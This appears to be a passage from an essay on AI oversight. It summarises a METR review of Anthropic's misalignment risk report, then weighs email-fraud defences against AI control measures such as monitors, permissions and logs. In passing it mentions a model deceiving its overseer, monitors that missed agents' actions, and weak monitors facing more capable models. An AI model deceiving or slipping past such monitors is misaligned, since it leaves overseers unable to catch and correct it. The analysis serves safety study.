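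In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of monitoring or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

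The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. A company with a veto has little reason to allow criticism it could easily disprove, so the negative findings are somewhat credible. By METR's reasoning, the reassuring part of the review will weaken as models become more capable.

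### How far the comparison supports optimism

An optimist can point out that email defenders have done reasonably well with far fewer advantages than AI developers have. They don't control the attacker, can't watch him work and have to accept mail from strangers. Even so, BEC losses had barely grown after inflation by the end of 2025, and the best detectors got their false-positive rates down to a few in a million or lower by using evidence other than wording. An AI developer can record everything its agent does, withhold permissions, delay irreversible actions and retrain the model whenever it catches the agent misbehaving. Screening now costs little, too. If email defenders can contain losses from criminals who get unlimited tries, AI developers should do better against a model that runs on their own computers and may get only one try.

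A sceptic would answer that email defence works partly because fraud victims complain to their banks and the FBI, whereas a model that deceives its overseer may leave nobody to complain. Anthropic didn't notice one of its four incidents until it was preparing files for someone else. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review their records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for that test, but a developer that does so in its riskiest tests gives up the advantages the optimist relies on. Flat fraud losses are also an average over thousands of cases, so they offer little reassurance if a single miss could be catastrophic.

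The sceptic has the better case about monitors that read what a model writes, especially if the model is more capable than the monitor. The optimist is strongest on permissions and independent records, and the fraud evidence supports those points well, since checks on accounts, links and payees have worked better than checks on prose. But limiting permissions protects only against actions that developers have thought to restrict, and every permission they withhold makes the agent less useful. Developers will therefore be tempted to relax the limits as their agents improve, which is also when a weaker monitor is least likely to catch a mistake.
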